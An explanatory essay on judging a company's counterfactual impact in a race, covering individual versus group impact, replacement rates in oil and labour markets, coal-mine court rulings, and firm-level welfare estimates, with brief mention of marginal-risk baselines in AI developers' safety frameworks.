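# Judging a company in a race by what would happen without it, without its rivals, and without the race

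## What does it mean to ask what the world would be like without a company?

The counterfactual impact of a company is the value of the world as it is, minus the value the world would have had without the company. Economists and evaluators use the word "impact" in this technical sense. *Building an Impact Rating*, a course for investors from Impact Frontiers, defines impact as the outcome people experience because of an organisation's activities, minus the outcome they would probably have experienced without the organisation. The subtraction avoids the common mistake of crediting a company with what would have happened anyway. A pharmacy that fills a thousand prescriptions a week has done little for its customers if another pharmacy across the street would have filled them all.

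The calculation gets harder when companies race. In a race, several actors compete for a prize that goes wholly or mostly to whoever arrives first, such as a patent, a scientific discovery or the lead in a new technology, and each watches the others. A careful company may win customers who would otherwise have gone to a careless one, but its presence may also frighten the careless one into hurrying. So the company can look good for the world if we imagine only that company gone, but bad if we imagine its rivals gone as well. The whole field can look worse still compared with a world in which the same companies did the same work at their own pace. These judgments can all be correct because each compares the actual world with a different imagined alternative, or baseline.

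Allcott, Montanari and colleagues (2023), in *An Economic View of Corporate Social Impact*, wrote the definition down for markets. Let V stand for the welfare of society when a given set of firms is present. The impact of firm A is then

V(all firms) − V(all firms except A).

They measure welfare as a weighted sum of how well each person fares, so neighbours who breathe a factory's smoke count along with its customers and workers. Someone who values worlds differently will still subtract the value of the world without the company from the value of the world with it, but will use different numbers.

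### What "without the company" leaves open

The phrase "without this company" could describe many different worlds. Philosophers call sentences about what would have happened counterfactual conditionals, and a stock example from W. V. Quine shows how much they depend on context. Someone could say that if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains that a speaker discussing Caesar's brutality can naturally assert the first, and a speaker discussing his choice of weapons the second, because context limits which possibilities count. A speaker describing the world without a company has to specify whom to remove, from what date, how everyone else responds, and over what period to count the results.

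Even if taking away company A would make the world worse, taking away both A and B might do less harm, or none, because adding a condition to a counterfactual can reverse its answer. A certain dry match would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if someone had struck it in a room without oxygen. In longer chains, which philosophers call Sobel sequences after Howard Sobel, the answer can flip back and forth as the "if" clause grows. An Olympic athlete would have won the race, would have lost it with a broken leg, and would have won it with a broken leg if the other racers had been snails. "Without A", "without A and B" and "without A, B and C" form the same kind of chain, so nobody can infer the verdict on one from the verdict on another.

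The date matters because closing company A now would leave in place what it has already done, including its published methods, the people it trained and the rivals it provoked, while preventing its founding ten years ago would remove some or all of these. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, set out a recipe for suppositions about a particular time. The actual past stays as it was until shortly before that time. A brief transition, which avoids an impossible jump, then makes the supposition true with no more departure from the actual world than it needs, and events run on under the actual laws of nature. Lewis thought the recipe too narrow for a general theory, partly because some suppositions have no date, such as the supposition that kangaroos had no tails. "If there were no company A" also has no date until someone adds a year.

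The recipe also rules out revising the past to make A's absence easier to believe, which Lewis called back-tracking. For example, someone may reason that A's founders would have stayed with their old employer only if it had been more careful, so a world without A must also have a more careful employer. Lewis allowed that back-tracking suits some conversations, but people ordinarily hold the past fixed. Someone who back-tracks here claims only to remove A but also improves the old employer.

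If one company disappeared, the others would respond. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for tracing harm done by groups of AI agents (programs that act on their own), distinguishes two measures of an agent's effect. For the first, an investigator replays the recorded events with one agent suppressed and every other agent free to compensate. For the second, the investigator also keeps chosen events as they actually happened, so that the other agents cannot step in. An agent may make no difference on the first measure and a large one on the second if another agent was ready to do its work.

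Economic historians face the same choice. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 64 percent. When they allowed people to adapt, they found that feasible extensions to the inland waterways would have offset 13 percent of the loss, and better country roads 20 percent. Most of the loss would have remained after either adjustment, but they could only know this by estimating the adjustments.

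"Without A" may mean that nothing replaces company A or that another company does, and the difference also matters. *Agents that Matter* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, compares removing an agent with swapping the model behind it for another. Removing an agent lowered the team's success in 91 percent of the combinations studied, while swapping the model changed success only a little for most agents.

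Allcott and colleagues point out that the choice of period can almost determine the answer by itself. In the days after a sudden exit, customers and employees suffer large disruptions. Over a very long time, the firm's impact may shrink nearly to nothing because competitors can make the same products. They consider both extremes too trivial to be interesting and focus on the first few years after an exit. In their model, the remaining firms can change their prices, but their products and cost functions stay fixed. In a race, the choice of period may even determine whether a company's impact looks good or bad, because the benefits of early arrival can come at once and the harm from haste years later.

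### Four comparisons

One can imagine removing several different things from the world. Removing a single company, while all the others stay and respond, gives that company's individual impact. Removing its rivals and leaving the company in place gives the rivals' group impact, which is the counterfactual impact of several actors when they are removed together. Removing the company and its rivals gives the group impact of the whole field. One can also keep all the actors and remove only the pressure to be first. The value they would produce without that pressure, minus the value they produce under it, is the value lost to the race.

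Allcott and colleagues use a simple example to show how much individual and group impact can differ. Two identical firms sell the same product at the same constant cost. If one firm exits, welfare does not change, but if both exit, it falls by some amount X. Each firm therefore has an individual impact of zero, although the pair has a group impact of X.

Their other illustration is the cigarette industry, where a company's impact can have the opposite sign from the industry's. Smoking harms bystanders, an externality (a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction), and it harms smokers in ways they fail to weigh when they buy. The industry as a whole may therefore have a very negative impact. But if smokers would smoke just as much whichever brands were on sale, closing one company would prevent no illness. It would only deprive some smokers of the brand they liked, so the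 company would have a positive individual impact. The example shows only that this is possible, and whether demand for cigarettes is really that rigid is an empirical question.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found something close to a comparison without the pressure to be first in structural biology. This sounds like the least practical of the comparisons, since nobody can close a race the way an owner closes a firm. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which attaches objective measures of quality to each one. In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who spends longer on a project improves it but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most entrants, so scientists rush those the most.

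Data from the archive support this. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would receive, and treated that prediction as a measure of promise. Scientists finished structures at the 90th percentile of promise more than two months faster than those at the 10th, and the more promising structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

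Racing is the most likely reason that structures of promising proteins tend to be of lower quality. Those proteins might instead be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, federally funded teams whose mission is to deposit a wide variety of structures. Only about 20 percent of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of everyone else's, which suggests that the groups care less about being first. If difficulty explained the low quality, the link between promise and low quality should have been just as strong among these groups, but it was weaker.

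The size of the damage depends on when it is measured. When the structures were first deposited, the damage was lost quality. Later teams redid many of the poor structures and recovered most of that quality, so over the decades the damage is mainly the money spent redoing the work, which Hill and Stein put at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. That estimate counts repairs but leaves out any benefit of having the structures sooner, so it is not a complete cost of the race. The structural-genomics teams are also an imperfect stand-in for a world without racing, because most others in their field raced.

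### Three firms in a race

In an invented example that brings the four comparisons together, firms A, B and C are racing to release the same new technology, and only A is careful. Each possible world has a value on a single scale, with zero for a world that has none of the three firms. The values illustrate the structure of the comparisons and do not measure any real industry.

| Who is present | Value of that world | What is missing from it | Impact of what is missing (−20 minus the value) |
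|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, racing (the actual world) | −20 | nothing | |
| B and C | −24 | A | +4 |
| A and C | −10 | B | −10 |
| A and B | −10 | C | −10 |
| A alone | 10 | B and C | −30 |
| B alone | 4 | A and C | −24 |
| C alone | 4 | A and B | −24 |
| none | 0 | A, B and C | −20 |
| A, B and C, with no race | 12 | the pressure to be first | −32 |

A's individual impact is −20 − (−24) = +4, because without A the other two would keep racing and the world would be slightly worse. B and C each have an individual impact of −20 − (−10) = −10. The group impact is −20 − 10 = −30 for B and C, −20 − 4 = −24 for A and B, and −20 − 0 = −20 for all three. The race makes the world worse by 12 − (−20) = 32.

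The world would lose 4 if only A were removed, but gain 24 if both A and B were removed. A's employees can therefore truthfully say that the world is better with A in it, and a critic can truthfully say that it would be better with none of these firms. As in the example of the athlete and the snails, the answer reverses as more is removed, though here it reverses fewer times.

The two statements are compatible because whether A is good for the world depends on which other companies are present. If B and C are already racing recklessly, A adds some care and perhaps draws customers away from worse products, which raises the world's value from −24 to −20. That is still 20 below its value with none of the companies. A alone would add 10. If only B were present, adding A would lower the value by 14, from 4 to −10, because B would then have someone to race against.

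### Why the impacts do not add up

The individual impacts sum to 4 − 10 − 10 = −16, while the three firms together have an impact of −20. The figures differ for two reasons.

One cause is that rivals can replace some of what a company provides. On their own, the three firms would be worth 10, 4 and 4, which adds up to 18. Together, without a race, they are worth only 12. The difference of 6 is overlap, since some of the people A serves would have found what they needed at B or C. The other cause is that rivals speed one another up. When the same three firms are under pressure to be first, their joint value drops by another 32, from 12 to −20.

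Gap-filling tends to make the individual impacts sum to less than the whole. A comment on the blog post *marginal risk is bs* gives an extreme case. Suppose that each of three developers has an independent 80 percent chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone, and that the first such system has only a 10 percent chance of being safe. The probability of catastrophe is then 89.28 percent. With two developers it would be 86.4 percent, and with one it would be 72 percent. Each developer's individual impact is therefore 2.88 percentage points of added risk. The three impacts add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk. The catastrophe is overdetermined, meaning that it has several sufficient causes, so removing any one of them changes little or nothing. The calculation assumes that no developer speeds up because of the others, so the gap arises only because the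 remaining developers could still build such a system if one were removed.

When firms speed one another up, the sum of their individual impacts can instead overstate the harm they do together. Suppose C had never entered, so the actual world had only A and B and a value of −10. A's individual impact would be −10 − 4 = −14, and B's would be −10 − 10 = −20. These add up to −34, more than three times the harm the two firms do together. Without either firm there would be no race, so each firm's impact includes all the damage from the race. Good works can be double counted in the same way. In an example from the essay *Shapley values*, Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and yields 15 units of good. Neither gift achieves anything without the other, so each donor has an individual impact of 15, and the two impacts add up to 30, twice the good the project actually does.

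With three firms, the race continues if any one of them leaves. If B leaves, A still has to race C, so the world improves by only 10 units, to −10. The same happens if C leaves and B stays. B and C therefore have individual impacts of −10 each, but their group impact is −30, because A can slow down only if both leave. The remaining 10 units of harm cannot be attributed to either firm alone. Dividing the total among the firms is a separate problem that subtraction does not solve.

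Epidemiologists faced the same problem with vaccines. Causal studies generally assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. That assumption usually fails for infectious diseases, because a vaccinated person may also protect the neighbours. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes trials in which researchers randomise whole groups first and then individuals within each group, so that they can estimate different effects separately. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* defines the direct effect as the difference between people who receive an intervention and people who do not, while coverage in the group stays fixed. It defines the spillover effect as the difference between people who go without the intervention at two different levels of coverage. An experimenter who varied only one person's treatment at a time would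 miss the spillover. A handful of companies cannot supply hundreds of groups to randomise, but the same reasoning applies to them, and even a hundred measurements of single exits would not show what happens when every company leaves.

### Which decision each comparison serves

Individual impact suits a decision that changes only one firm. A's owners, deciding whether to close this year, should look at the +4, provided that B and C would keep racing anyway. They should not use that figure to defend the field as a whole. Individual impact also depends heavily on the date at which the firm is removed. Suppose C's founders entered only because A's early success showed them there was money to be made. If A had never opened, only B would exist, and the outcome would be 4. The impact of founding A is then −20 − 4 = −24, while the impact of keeping it open today is still +4, so someone could consistently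 regret that A was founded and oppose closing it now.

Individual impact has a further weakness when every firm uses it. AI developers often judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to a baseline such as human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own last model, or a competitor's model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate lists for what the company plans to do regardless of what others do and what the whole industry would need to do.

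*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI systems with one that already contains the most dangerous models available, and observes that developers do not consistently say which they mean. Compared with the more dangerous world, almost any new model adds little risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines may let total risk rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every individual assessment can be correct while no one measures the total risk to the public.

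The group impact of the rivals is useful to someone who has power over them. A regulator who could close B and C would gain 30 units by doing so, which is a fair measure of the harm their presence does given that A stays. It would be a mistake to credit A with those 30 units, or with the value of 10 that it would have if it were alone. A is not alone, and nobody has observed how it would behave without rivals. The assumption that it would behave well is a guess that might be wrong in either direction, since a firm without competitors has more freedom both to take care and to neglect its customers.

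Imagining the world without all three firms shows whether the field as it now operates is worth having. The group impact is −20, so it is not. This doesn't show which firm is to blame or that a ban is the best policy. A ban would move the world from −20 to 0, but ending the race while keeping the firms would move it to 12. A government that looked only at the group impact would miss this better option.

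Governments and firms can use the cost of the race, 32 in the example, to judge how much they would gain from an agreement to slow down, and so how much effort the agreement would be worth. The figure doesn't help them decide how to reach one or who should give way. The world without the race is also the hardest of the three to imagine. Removing a firm is a definite change, but to remove the pressure to be first, we have to say what would set the pace instead and whether all the firms would still take part. In Hill and Stein's model, the prospect of a large reward draws scientists into a project. If the prize for arriving first brought C into the field, a world with all three firms and no race may not have been possible. The right figure to compare with −20 might then be the value of A and B working unhurried, which the table does not contain.

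## Would someone else have done it anyway?

A company that does harm can tell its critics that a competitor would do the same if it stopped. A mine owner may say that steelmakers would buy their coal elsewhere, and a banker may say that the bank would hire the next applicant. In Allcott and colleagues' example of two identical firms, either firm could say this truthfully, because the other would take over all its customers. Usually, though, when a firm stops, others make up only part of what it supplied. The share they make up is called the replacement rate.

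The rate runs from 0, where all the output disappears with the firm, to 1, where none of it does. "Someone else would have done it" is partly true at any rate above 0, but only a rate very close to 1 supports a firm's claim that its closure would change nothing. If a mine produces a million tonnes of coal a year and the rate is 0.4, closing the mine takes 600,000 tonnes a year off the market.

### How prices determine the rate

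When a small supplier leaves a competitive market, less is on sale and the price rises. The higher price leads the remaining suppliers to produce more and buyers to purchase less, and the replacement rate depends on which side reacts more strongly. Economists measure these reactions with elasticities. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which suppliers raise their output when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage change in what buyers purchase for the same price increase, and it is negative because they purchase less.

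Suppose the departing supplier had 1 percent of the market and the price rises by x percent. The other suppliers then add e_s·x percent of the market's output, and buyers do without |e_d|·x percent. The price stops rising when the two together fill the gap:

e_s·x + |e_d|·x = 1, so x = 1 / (e_s + |e_d|).

The others supply e_s·x of the missing 1 percent, which gives

replacement rate = e_s / (e_s + |e_d|).

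*Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) derives the same formula for an oil field that closes early. If suppliers and buyers are equally sensitive to the price, other producers replace half the lost output. They would replace all of it only if buyers bought the same amount at any price, or if suppliers could expand without limit at the current price. Prest and colleagues find both implausible for oil. Drivers respond to the price of petrol, and if supply could expand without limit, changes in demand would never move the price of oil.

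The formula assumes that the supplier would otherwise have stayed in business. If an oil field was about to shut down anyway, closing it doesn't reduce supply, whatever the elasticities. The formula also assumes that suppliers sell similar products, as oil producers roughly do. Where brands differ, a researcher needs to know which customers would accept which substitutes. Allcott and colleagues used surveys to learn this for 74 firms.

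A race can also make the formula fail, because rivals respond directly to one another as well as to the price. If a company's presence makes its rivals hurry, they may produce less in the first few years after it leaves, which would make the replacement rate negative over those years.

### Oil

Caldara, Cavallo and Iacoviello (2019), in *Oil price elasticities and oil price fluctuations*, estimated the elasticities of supply and demand for the world oil market. Price and output figures alone are not enough to determine them. Unexpected monthly changes in the oil price and in world production are uncorrelated, which is consistent with many pairs of elasticities and with almost any answer to how much of a lost barrel others would replace. For example, a supply elasticity of 0 and a demand elasticity of −1 would fit the data, and nobody would replace the barrel. A supply elasticity close to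 0.5 and a demand elasticity of −0.05 would also fit, and others would replace about 91 percent of it.

To choose between the pairs, Caldara and colleagues looked for large drops in one country's production that had nothing to do with the state of the market, and measured how producers and consumers in other countries reacted to the price. This gave elasticities of 0.08 and −0.08. The nearest pair that also fitted the worldwide data was 0.10 and −0.14. With those values, the replacement rate is

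0.10 / (0.10 + 0.14) ≈ 0.42.

If a small producer stops pumping 100 barrels, others pump about 42 more and the world uses about 58 fewer. With the original elasticities, 0.08 for supply and −0.08 for demand, both figures would be 50.

These elasticities come from monthly data for 1985 to 2015, so they describe the first reaction to a loss of supply. Kilian's *Understanding the Estimation of Oil Demand and Oil Supply Elasticities* puts the one-month elasticity of supply close to zero, in which case other producers would replace almost none of the oil at first. Over several years, producers can drill new wells and drivers can buy different cars, so both elasticities grow. The replacement rate rises if the supply elasticity grows by a larger factor than the demand elasticity, and falls if it grows by a smaller one. Prest and colleagues argue for using long-run elasticities to judge a closure,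 which makes 42 percent a poor guide to its permanent effect.

In most versions of Harold Hotelling's older theory of exhaustible resources, producers eventually extract everything in the ground, and a higher price only makes them do it sooner. Other producers would therefore replace some of the lost oil this decade but none of it in the long run. Prest and colleagues reject the theory for this purpose because it has weak empirical support and because cheap alternatives to oil may mean that some oil is never extracted.

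### The Keystone XL pipeline

The same arithmetic applies to a new source of supply, since an extra barrel lowers the price and discourages production elsewhere. Keystone XL was a proposed pipeline from the oil sands of Canada to refineries and ports in the United States. President Obama had said he would approve it only if it did not significantly worsen carbon pollution. Erickson and Lazarus (2014), in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets*, estimated that each extra barrel produced because of the pipeline would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels. Their central elasticities were 0.13 for supply and −0.2 for demand, so the other 0.4 barrels or so would displace oil from elsewhere.

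They estimated that the pipeline would add between almost zero and 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, depending on how much extra oil production it caused. The State Department had estimated between 1 and 27 million tonnes, without counting effects on the world oil market.

The range is so wide because the pipeline might have a substitute. If oil companies would otherwise send the same oil by rail, the pipeline adds no production and the 0.6 is multiplied by zero. One commentator, Andrew Leach, assumed that rail could carry all of it and so found almost no effect. Lazarus and Erickson (2014) replied in *A critique of our Keystone paper is probably not precisely correct, either* that regulation and local opposition might hold back the alternatives. They thought the pipeline was unlikely to add nothing, and just as unlikely to add exactly its full capacity of 830,000 barrels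 a day.

Another critic, Michael Levi, objected that Lazarus and Erickson's result depended on the price they had assumed, about $101 a barrel. They agreed that at $65 to $75 the elasticity of supply would be about 0.85 instead of 0.13, which would cut the maximum from 110 million tonnes to 54 million. But the State Department's analysis suggested that at those lower prices the pipeline could substantially increase oil sands production. At a lower price, then, the pipeline would add more oil sands production, but more of the added oil would displace oil from elsewhere. An estimate that included only one of these effects could be badly wrong about the change in emissions.

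### When the replacement is cleaner or dirtier

A newer estimate by Prest and colleagues counts emissions as well as barrels. If the closed field emits e_q per barrel, the replacement oil emits e per barrel on average, and others replace a share L of the lost barrels, then closing the field cuts emissions by e_q − e·L per barrel. They drew elasticities from earlier research and emissions from data on 586 oil and gas fields, and ran 1.53 million simulations to allow for the uncertainty in both. In their central estimates, removing a barrel avoids 40 to 50 percent of the emissions from producing and burning it. Emissions fell in nearly 99 percent of the simulations.

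A barrel from the Canadian oil sands is responsible for about 650 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. Removing that barrel saves about 350 kilograms if the replacement comes from fields around the world in proportion to their output, but only about 280 if it comes from other oil sands. Saving 280 kilograms, or 43 percent of 650, implies that other producers replace somewhat more than half of the oil, compared with the 42 percent replacement implied by the short-run elasticities.

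A company that runs a cleaner operation than its rivals can therefore claim that someone else would do worse, not merely the same, and that its closure would increase total harm even though total output fell. Prest and colleagues found a small chance of this for relatively clean oil, mainly if only much dirtier sources such as the oil sands replaced it. They considered such substitutions less plausible, since light oil's more natural replacement is other light oil. To support the claim, the company needs evidence of how much others would supply and who they would be.

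### Jobs

People choosing careers have used the same argument. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good through their work, discussed it in an early article, *The replaceability effect*. The article imagines someone who joins an investment bank to give half their salary to charity, and assumes for the sake of argument that banking does harm. If this person refuses the job, someone else will take it, do much the same harm and probably give away far less, since the top fifth of spenders donated only about 0.4 percent of their spending. The article concludes that the harm of taking the job is smaller than it first appears, though still real.

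A later 80,000 Hours post, *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, treats the number of jobs as variable. When one more person looks for work in an occupation, pay falls very slightly, so employers create some jobs and some other workers leave for different occupations. On average, the newcomer adds |e_d| / (e_s + |e_d|) jobs, where e_d now describes employers and e_s describes workers. This is 1 minus the replacement rate, and it also lies between 0 and 1.

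According to the post, this applies even to one person, though it may seem that no employer would notice a single extra applicant. If a thousand extra applicants would change hiring, someone among them must be the one who prompts an employer to create a job. Nobody knows in advance who that will be, so each can expect to have a thousandth of the effect.

The post's estimates of how many jobs a newcomer adds vary widely by occupation. A newcomer adds almost no jobs where a quota fixes the number of places, as in British medical schools. In banking and consultancy, a newcomer probably adds less than half a job, because people with those skills can easily work elsewhere. In charities, the figure may be between half a job and a whole one, because workers there are reluctant to leave. These are informed guesses, and the writer found little research on the elasticities of particular occupations.

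Some employers do not have a fixed number of vacancies. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that hires as many qualified people as it can find, so someone who joins does not take anyone else's place.

In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologised for having sometimes presented "a misleadingly simple view", in which a worker's direct impact typically counts for almost nothing. It had used this view as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It was also concerned that the argument had discouraged people from working at organisations that do a lot of good, because it makes good work look pointless too.

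The post kept the distinction between what a worker does and what difference the worker makes. Its correction was that the difference is smaller than the worker's direct effect by an unknown amount, and that even half of a large harm is a large harm. If the best candidate declines a job, the employer may leave it unfilled or hire someone much worse. And the person who would have taken the job does something else instead, which may also be valuable. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has probably not saved 100 people who would otherwise have died, but we can't conclude that the surgeon saved no one without finding out who else was available and what they would have done.

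### How courts treat the argument

Lawyers commonly use the but-for test to decide whether someone caused a harm. The test asks whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did. If so, the defendant did not cause it. This is a yes-or-no version of individual impact, and it works well enough when a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist.

The test fails under overdetermination. Suppose two people separately light fires that merge and destroy a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so under the test, neither person caused the destruction. Courts often make an exception in such cases and treat each fire as a cause, whatever philosophers conclude about the wrong each person did.

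A mine owner who says another mine would supply the same coal also relies on the but-for test, but with weaker facts, because both fires actually burned, while the other mine's extra coal is only a forecast. A court can ask how good that forecast is. The leading cases come from environmental and planning law, where judges review an official's decision to allow a mine, so nobody has to prove who caused a particular flood or drought.

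In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, reviewed the Bureau's decision to lease four tracts of coal in Wyoming. The leases were meant to extend the lives of two mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. US law required the Bureau, a federal agency, to compare the environmental effects of granting the leases with those of refusing them. The Bureau concluded that carbon dioxide emissions would be the same either way because it assumed a replacement rate of exactly 1, meaning that power stations would get the same amount of coal from elsewhere.

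The judges found nothing in the agency's evidence to support this. The agency had not shown that other mines could supply another 230 million tons a year, or do so at a similar price. It had even predicted that the replacement coal would cost more. In one scenario from a government forecast that the agency relied on, coal cost 52 percent more in 2030 and the country used 16 percent less of it, which corresponds to a demand elasticity of roughly −0.3. At that elasticity, other mines would replace even 90 percent of the lost coal only if the elasticity of supply were about 2.7.

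The Tenth Circuit held that the assumption was unsupported, and also irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. The judges ordered the agency to redo its analysis but left the leases in force. They did not estimate the rate themselves or require the agency to use an economic model. The agency could still find that others would replace most of the coal if it had evidence.

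Two years later, the New South Wales Land and Environment Court (2019) went further in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning*. A company wanted to mine coking coal, which steelmakers use, in the state. The mine and its coal would have emitted the equivalent of at least 37.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The company's expert predicted that if Australia did not supply the coal, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, possibly with lower environmental standards. Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case* calls this argument the "Drug Dealers Defence", after the dealer who says customers would just buy from someone else. Earlier Australian cases had accepted the argument, according to a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq.

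Chief Judge Brian Preston rejected this argument, partly for lack of evidence. India had taxed coal and was expanding renewable energy, and poorer countries might follow Australia's lead in refusing new mines. The company had produced no evidence about the prices that would determine whether foreign coal could replace its own. Preston also objected that, whatever the evidence about the market, a mine's unacceptable effect on the environment does not become acceptable because some hypothetical other mine might have the same effect.

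This seems to conflict with another of Preston's findings, that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand for coking coal. He used that finding to show that production would not move abroad and that steelmakers did not need the new mine. But if those mines would fully replace the new mine's coal, refusing the new mine would barely reduce emissions. The findings are compatible if the other mines would supply only part of the coal, or would supply it at a higher price that led steelmakers to use less. Preston did not estimate how much they would supply, but the outcome did not depend on this, because the new mine's effects on the landscape and on local people were enough to justify refusing it.

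The same question came before England's High Court in *Friends of the Earth Limited v Secretary of State for Levelling Up* (2024), after a minister granted permission for a planned coal mine at Whitehaven in Cumbria. According to the law firm Richard Buxton's *Successful Challenge to Cumbria Coal Mine*, the mining company argued that every tonne from Whitehaven would mean exactly one tonne less from elsewhere, so nobody needed to assess the emissions from burning it. By the time of the hearing, the government accepted that the permission could not stand, and only the company defended it.

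Mr Justice Holgate quashed the permission on four grounds, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *Cumbria Coal Mine Permission Quashed on Four Grounds* (2024). One was that the minister had failed to assess the emissions from burning the coal. Another was that the minister's approach to replacement was inconsistent and irrational, according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court quashes Whitehaven coal mine permission*.

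These rulings put pressure on anyone who argues that other mines would replace a refused one to show how much replacement there would be. They don't settle what an official should do when good evidence puts the replacement rate at 0.95. Preston's further objection would still exclude the argument, at least while the alternative remained uncertain. But an official who cared only about total emissions would have to admit that, at that rate, refusing one mine achieved little.

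### When every supplier can say it

Suppose 20 mines each supply 5 percent of a market, and if any one closed, the others would replace 95 percent of its output. Each owner could truthfully say that closing their mine would reduce the total supply by 0.25 percent (5 percent of 5 percent). These 20 reductions add up to 5 percent of the supply, but closing all 20 mines would remove all of it.

As more suppliers leave together, fewer remain to respond to the higher price. If suppliers with a share s of the market leave, and all suppliers are equally sensitive to the price, the replacement rate is roughly

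(1 − s)·e_s / ((1 − s)·e_s + |e_d|).

With the short-run oil elasticities, the replacement rate is 42 percent when one small producer leaves, about 26 percent when half of the world's production stops, and 0 when all of it stops, since no producer is left to replace it. The 26 percent figure is very rough, because elasticities estimated from ordinary price changes may not hold when the price rises several-fold.

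An early 80,000 Hours article warned that if everyone takes the dirty job because they assume someone else would, they may all end up worse off than if they had agreed to refuse. The Hague Court of Appeal considered the same problem in 2018, when the Dutch government argued that its country's emissions were too small to matter. The judges replied that every state could then excuse itself by pointing to the inaction of the others, and that the Urgenda Foundation, which had brought the case, could not summon them all before a Dutch court. The NSW Land and Environment Court later quoted this passage.

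An authority that rules on one mine at a time can make the same mistake. If all 20 owners apply to it for permission, and it assumes each time that the other 19 mines will operate, it will conclude each time that refusal would save almost nothing. It will then approve all 20, even though none of them can open without its permission.

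## What is lost if one firm closes, and what if its whole industry does?

An authority that judges 20 mines one at a time needs to know both each mine's individual impact and its share of the combined impact of all 20. Allcott and colleagues calculated both figures for 74 large companies in 12 industries, including Walmart's grocery business and the makers of Sensodyne toothpaste. For some companies the two figures differ more than tenfold, and for a few they have opposite signs. The *Journal of Finance* published the study in February 2026, and the working paper, last revised in April 2025, lists the results firm by firm.

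### From survey answers to dollars

Most of the value they found is consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and its price. Someone who would pay up to $5 for a box of cereal and gets it for $3 has a surplus of $2. If that brand disappeared, the buyer might switch to another that gives a surplus of $1.50, and would lose only 50 cents. If all cereal disappeared, the buyer would lose the whole $2.

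To find out how good people's alternatives are, Allcott and colleagues surveyed Americans online in July and November 2021. They threw out 23 percent of the responses, mostly for failed attention checks or implausible spending figures, and kept 3,544. For every industry except oil, they asked people which brand they had bought last and whether they would still have bought from the same firm if its prices had been 25 percent higher. They asked Chevrolet owners, for example, about a price increase on everything General Motors makes, so switching to a Cadillac would not count as leaving. They also asked what people would do if every price in the market doubled.

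The 25 percent question shows how easily a firm's customers would switch to a rival, and the doubling question shows how easily they would give up the product. On average, 63 percent of customers would stay with their firm after a 25 percent price increase. The figure was 75 percent for BMW and 29 percent for Hyundai. If all prices doubled, people would still buy about 80 percent as much toothpaste but only about 45 percent as many restaurant meals.

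The researchers used these answers to estimate a demand curve for each firm, which gives the consumer surplus. To infer profits, they assumed that every firm already charges its most profitable price. If a firm's customers would tolerate a higher price, the firm must already be charging well above its cost, or it would have raised the price. Under this assumption, a dollar of sales costs BMW about 70 cents to produce and Hyundai about 80.

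Worker surplus, the counterpart for employees, is how much better off they are in their present job than in the next best one. When asked whether they would stay if their employer cut everyone's pay by 10 percent, 55 percent of people said they would. Since so many would leave because of a cut that size, the average job can't be worth much more to a worker than the next best one. The estimated surplus is roughly $10,700 a year per worker.

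The researchers took their estimates of externalities from earlier work. They counted $190 against each firm for every metric ton of carbon dioxide, plus health costs for beer, cigarettes and soda. For cigarettes and soda, they also counted internalities, the harms that buyers do to themselves and fail to weigh at the time.

Finally, they removed each firm from the model, let the remaining firms choose new prices, and added up the changes in two ways. One counts every dollar equally. The other weights each dollar in inverse proportion to the recipient's after-tax income, so a dollar counts for more when it goes to a poorer person. On the weighted scale, a dollar of corporate profit counts for about 12 cents, because most of it goes to the richest shareholders.

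### One firm, or its share of the industry

Allcott and colleagues calculated a firm's share of its industry's impact using the Shapley value, which is the firm's average contribution over every order in which the firms could have joined the industry. In their example of two identical firms, each has an individual impact of zero, but the pair has a value of X. The first to join adds X, and the second adds nothing. Each firm joins first in half of the possible orders, so its share is X/2.

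The actual results, in billions of dollars a year, include several gaps nearly as striking:

| Firm | Individual impact, equal weights | Share of industry impact, equal weights | Individual impact, weighted by income | Share of industry impact, weighted by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart (groceries) | 183.2 | 476.8 | 150.5 | 384.7 |
| BMW | 13.8 | 23.1 | 8.5 | 11.9 |
| Hyundai | 2.1 | 34.3 | 4.4 | 41.8 |
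| Frontier Airlines | −0.3 | 2.4 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| Exxon | −3.6 | −1.3 | 16.4 | 15.9 |
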